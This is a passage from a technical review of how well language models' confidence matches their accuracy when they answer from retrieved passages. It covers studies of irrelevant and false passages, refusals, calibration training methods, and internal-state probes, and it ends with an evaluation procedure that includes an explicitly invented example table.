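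The lowest scores are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem. If a model is fully confident in every answer, its Brier score equals its error rate, so a model that is wrong 2.6 percent of the time would score 0.026. The supporting passage clearly made the questions easier, but the score provides little information about whether the model was less confident in its few wrong answers.

On the English questions, irrelevant passages worsened all three agreement measures but improved all four stated-confidence measures, one of them from 0.445 to 0.139. The stated-confidence measures also improved on the Chinese questions, though one by only 0.003. If a model starts out far too confident, becoming less sure can bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. The set of scored answers may also have changed, because Zhou and colleagues excluded refusals.

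The similarity measures got worse even when a passage supported the answer, perhaps because they are on the wrong scale. A measure that stays near 0.5 when almost every answer is right has a Brier score of about 0.25, however well it ranks the answers.

### Known questions, unknown questions and refusals

Zhou and colleagues also sorted questions into four groups by how reliably the model answered them without passages, from "highly known" to "unknown". Without passages, the model was slightly underconfident on highly known questions and overconfident on the rest. With only irrelevant passages, it became strongly overconfident, and its confidence varied widely within every group. With one supporting passage, it tended to be underconfident, except on unknown questions, which are the main reason for giving a model passages.

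Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy on the better-known questions and raised it on the less-known ones. Part of this may be regression to the mean. A question that the model happened to get wrong in the sorting runs goes into the "unknown" group, and the model is likely to do better on it in any second attempt.

Irrelevant passages also made models refuse questions they could have answered. Qwen2.5-7B refused none of these questions without passages, 35.5 percent with ten irrelevant passages, and none with one supporting passage and nine irrelevant ones. The published rates imply that with ten irrelevant passages it also refused about 37 percent of the questions it couldn't answer, so its refusals barely depended on whether it knew the answer. Zhou and colleagues count a refusal as an error when the model knows the answer, though it may be correct if the user wants answers only from the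 documents.

Leaving out refusals can hide this problem. Qwen's score for sampling agreement on the Chinese questions barely changed when irrelevant passages were added. With refusals included, Qwen2.5-7B's overall Brier score rose from 0.245 to 0.325.

Training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong made it refuse even more. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 67.8 percent of the questions it could have answered. A better method compared the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to judge whether it could answer without them, and allowed a refusal only if it couldn't. With this method, the original model refused 28.2 percent of answerable questions, compared with 77.0 percent under a simple confidence threshold. The combined share of correct answers and appropriate refusals rose from 43.7 to 52.3 percent. This test used only irrelevant passages,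 which favors any method that falls back on the model's memory.

### Training models to allow for bad passages

Another approach is to train a model's stated confidence on prompts that include bad passages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *NOVA* with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, each model had an average expected calibration error above 0.4 when given three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary search system.

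To find out why, they gave two of the models a supporting passage and then added two more passages. When the added passages were false, stated confidence stayed about the same but calibration error rose. When they were irrelevant, or on the right topic but unhelpful, average stated confidence rose. Irrelevant text had usually lowered it in Kim and colleagues' tests, but those prompts had no supporting passage.

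Liu and colleagues then proposed three rules for models:

- If some passages are false, answer from memory, with the confidence you would have without passages.
- Ignore irrelevant passages.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The first rule is reasonable when a true passage conflicts with a false one and nothing shows which is more reliable. It goes too far if one is a survey map and the other an anonymous post, because a careful reader would learn something from the map. A model also can't apply the rule reliably to a single false passage, which may look just like a true correction of outdated knowledge.

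Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the bad passages for the training data. The model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and in each one it judged the passages, then answered and stated its confidence. The researchers kept about 2,000 responses that judged the passages correctly, followed the rules, and gave high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one. The table shows expected calibration error averaged over four question sets, all with a mix of good and bad passages.

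| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

Training lowered the average error from 0.405 to 0.296. Just adding the rules to the prompt achieved about half of this reduction, but it made three of the four models worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Training on answers and confidence figures without the passage judgments left the average error at 0.406, so the judgments seem important. All four trained models still had errors above 0.25, a level the paper describes as unsatisfactory.

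Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained token probability instead of stated confidence. Their models read five retrieved passages and either answer or reply "I don't know". Confidence, written c, is the average probability of the tokens in the reply. During training, each answer earns a reward:

right answer: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − 0.5 × c²

A wrong answer therefore receives a reward of −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.02 at 0.2. The reward for "I don't know" depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. When it answered four times, the reward is 0.47 if all four answers were wrong and −0.47 if all four were right.

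Calibration error fell in all six tests. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.193 on Natural Questions, from 0.147 to 0.133 on TriviaQA and from 0.433 to 0.348 on HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 0.444 to 0.266 on Natural Questions, from 0.239 to 0.172 on TriviaQA and from 0.513 to 0.338 on HotpotQA.

These figures include only the questions each model answered, and training changed which questions those were. On Natural Questions, the published rates imply that Llama 3 8B answered 64 percent of questions before training and 39 percent after. Right answers stayed at about 27 percent of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 37 to 12 percent. This benefits users, but the drop may have come mostly from the model declining to answer rather than becoming less confident in its mistakes. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence in the answers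 it gave rose from about 0.75 to 0.88.

### Comparing a claim with its rivals

Asking a model about a claim can make the claim seem more likely to it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows nothing about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. The model might give 60 percent confidence to the claim that Kang was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, also give 60 percent to 1990.

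The DINCO method has the model generate rival answers and rate its confidence in each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total confidence across all the answers, including the original. For example, if the model gives two birth years a confidence of 0.6 each, the corrected confidence is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. With four such years, it is 0.25. If the total is below 1, the original confidence stays the same. A separate model gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with a measure of agreement among sampled answers.

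The table shows expected calibration error for two models. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is right. SimpleQA is a set of difficult factual questions.

| Model and questions | Original confidence | After dividing by the total | After averaging with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |

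A version that needs only the model's text had an error of 0.161 for GPT-4.1. But its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for sampling agreement alone, so it would be a poor way to choose which answers to trust.

These tests had no retrieved passages, and the correction may work less well when a prompt includes one. Dividing by the total removes a boost to one answer only if the rival answers get a similar boost. Each birth year gets such a boost because it appears in its own prompt. But a passage that names only the Teme would favor the Teme in every prompt, including those about the Severn and the Wye, so most of the passage's effect would remain after the division.

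### Scoring the evidence separately

A correct answer can be based on incorrect evidence. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such cases by giving the evidence its own confidence score. In one example, a model correctly answers that Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award before Quentin Tarantino, but dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980 instead of 1951.

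The models wrote their evidence as short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Confidence in a fact was the share of ten sampled replies that contained it, and the score for the evidence as a whole was the lowest confidence among its facts. On 1,000 Japanese questions that needed several facts, this score identified right answers with wrong evidence better than confidence in the answer did. The AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.84 for Phi-4, from 0.59 to 0.74 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.53 to 0.69 for Llama 4 Maverick.

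Some wrong facts still had full confidence. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 of them and found that 49 percent were near misses with numbers or dates, such as 1873 for 1871. Another 10 percent repeated something from the question, which resembles contextual entrainment. For example, a model asked which of two cities has the azalea as its flower might confidently name the wrong one.

The models in this experiment wrote the evidence from memory. When passages are retrieved instead, it helps to separate what a passage says from whether it is right. Suppose a reader is 98 percent sure that a guidebook names the Teme, but thinks the guidebook is right only 70 percent of the time. On that evidence alone, the reader should be about 69 percent sure that the answer is the Teme.

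### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers with access to an open model can look for signs of error in its internal states. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using the model's internal states as it wrote the first token. One version used the *logit lens*, which converts the state at each layer into token probabilities and so shows how the prediction develops. The table gives the share of TriviaQA answers that each method classified correctly as right or wrong.

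| Model | Always guessing the more common result | Asking the model for its confidence | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 75.1% |

The overall accuracy of about 75 percent is less impressive for Gemma 2, because labeling every answer "right" would score 73.5 percent. Internal states helped most with Llama 2 13B, whose stated confidence was almost useless. With Llama 3 8B, they were no better than asking the model how confident it was.

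These prompts contained no passages, so they didn't test whether the classifier could catch errors caused by a false passage. For prompts with passages, Liu and colleagues used a different score. It compares the model's internal state as it writes the answer with the parts of the passage that received the most attention, then subtracts an estimate of how much the model drew on its own knowledge. This score distinguished correct passages from incorrect ones better than the model's stated confidence did. But because it measures how much the model relies on the passage, it can identify a false passage only if the model relies on it less than it would on a true one.

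### Do answer probabilities express confidence at all?

A score can predict whether an answer is right without being an estimate of the probability that it is right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this with methods from research on human and animal decisions. They showed models pictures and asked questions with two possible answers, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. They controlled how strongly each picture favored one answer and varied details irrelevant to the question. They measured the difference between the two answers' logits.

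If this difference reflects the evidence behind a decision, four things should happen:

- The model should choose an answer more often as the picture favors it more strongly.
- The logit difference should change in the same direction.
- Among equally difficult pictures, a larger difference should mean that the answer is more likely to be right.
- As the pictures get easier, the difference should grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones.

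The last and strictest prediction is that mistakes on easy pictures should be made with low confidence. When a picture strongly favors one answer, only an unusual amount of noise can lead to the other, and it will usually tip the decision by a small margin.

Qwen2.5 7B met all four predictions in three visual tasks. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, except that in one task Gemma 3 didn't become less confident in its wrong answers. The pattern also held when Qwen compared the populations of two cities from memory, though it got only 61.8 percent of the comparisons right. The pattern held only partly in harder visual reasoning with blurred images. Right answers still tended to have a larger logit difference, but the difference for wrong answers did not shrink as the images became clearer.

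In simple decisions, answer probabilities help predict whether the answer is right. But these tests rest on the assumption that mistakes come from noise. When a false passage clearly supports a wrong answer, the evidence itself causes the mistake, so clearer evidence should make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also point out that their tests can't show whether the logit difference represents the chance of being right or only the strength of the evidence. Separating these would require varying how reliable the evidence is while keeping its strength the same. Kim and colleagues came close when they compared reputable and weak sources, but both kinds named the right answer. A proper test would use weak sources that are wrong more often and check whether token probability falls to match their lower accuracy.

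A confidence signal can also rank answers well while being too high or too low to base decisions on. In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues told the model to withhold any answer with less than a 60 percent chance of being right. It withheld 87.7 percent of its answers, although 91.2 percent of those were right. Of the answers it kept, 99.95 percent were right. The researchers call this near-optimal, which fairly describes its choice of which answers to keep, but the model was far stricter than instructed.

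*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing a model's confidence changes what it does. Gemma 3 27B answered difficult questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. The researchers measured the difference between its internal states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time when pushed toward low confidence, 28.2 percent without intervention, and 7.0 percent when pushed toward high confidence.

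This is good evidence that the internal signal affects behavior, though part of the effect may come from the definition of confidence. Confidence here is the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so the signal may include a simple preference for answering.

In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models, Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and token-based confidence. Stated confidence was the worse predictor of correct answers, but each measure helped predict when the model would abstain, even after accounting for the other.

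Raw probabilities can also be much too extreme. The researchers had to divide GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 to calibrate its answers. With two options, a logit difference of 4.1 gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.98 before the correction and 0.73 after it. Such rescaling can't correct for false passages. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.98 after both a true and a false passage, rescaling lowers both probabilities by the same amount.

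### How to check a system

Evaluations of systems that answer from documents should report calibration separately for each type of passage, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, all with a confidence of 0.80. It gets 76 of 80 right with supporting passages and four of 20 right with false passages. Overall accuracy is 0.80, so the calibration error is zero, even though the system is underconfident by 0.15 with supporting passages and overconfident by 0.60 with false ones.

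A more informative check has four steps:

1. Ask each question several times without a passage, and label it "known" if most replies are right.
2. Ask it again with a supporting passage, an irrelevant one and a false one, keeping the instructions the same.
3. For known and unknown questions separately, record the accuracy, average confidence and number of refusals with each type of passage.
4. Subtract accuracy from average confidence. A positive result means that the system is overconfident.

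The results might look like this invented example, in which each pair of figures is average confidence followed by accuracy.

| Passage | Known without context | Unknown without context |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.90 |
| Irrelevant | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.10 |
| False | 0.88, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.03 |

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.92, occurs on unknown questions with false passages. A careful reader with no other knowledge could be misled too, so the remedy is better sources. The gap of 0.43 on known questions with false passages is a clearer fault, because the model's existing knowledge should have lowered its confidence. With irrelevant passages, the model should refuse unknown questions or give them low confidence, but refusing a known question loses an answer it could have given.

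Each of the six groups needs enough questions, because with 100 answers and an accuracy near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Expected calibration error also tends to be too high in small groups, because chance differences in each bin add up, so the simple difference between confidence and accuracy is safer there. If the evaluator also wants calibration figures without passages, they should come from new replies, not the ones used to label questions as known or unknown.

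The check should use the confidence measure that the system's users will see, since stated confidence and sampling agreement can change in opposite directions. To estimate the system's performance in use, the evaluator can then weight the six groups by how often each occurs in the system's real searches.
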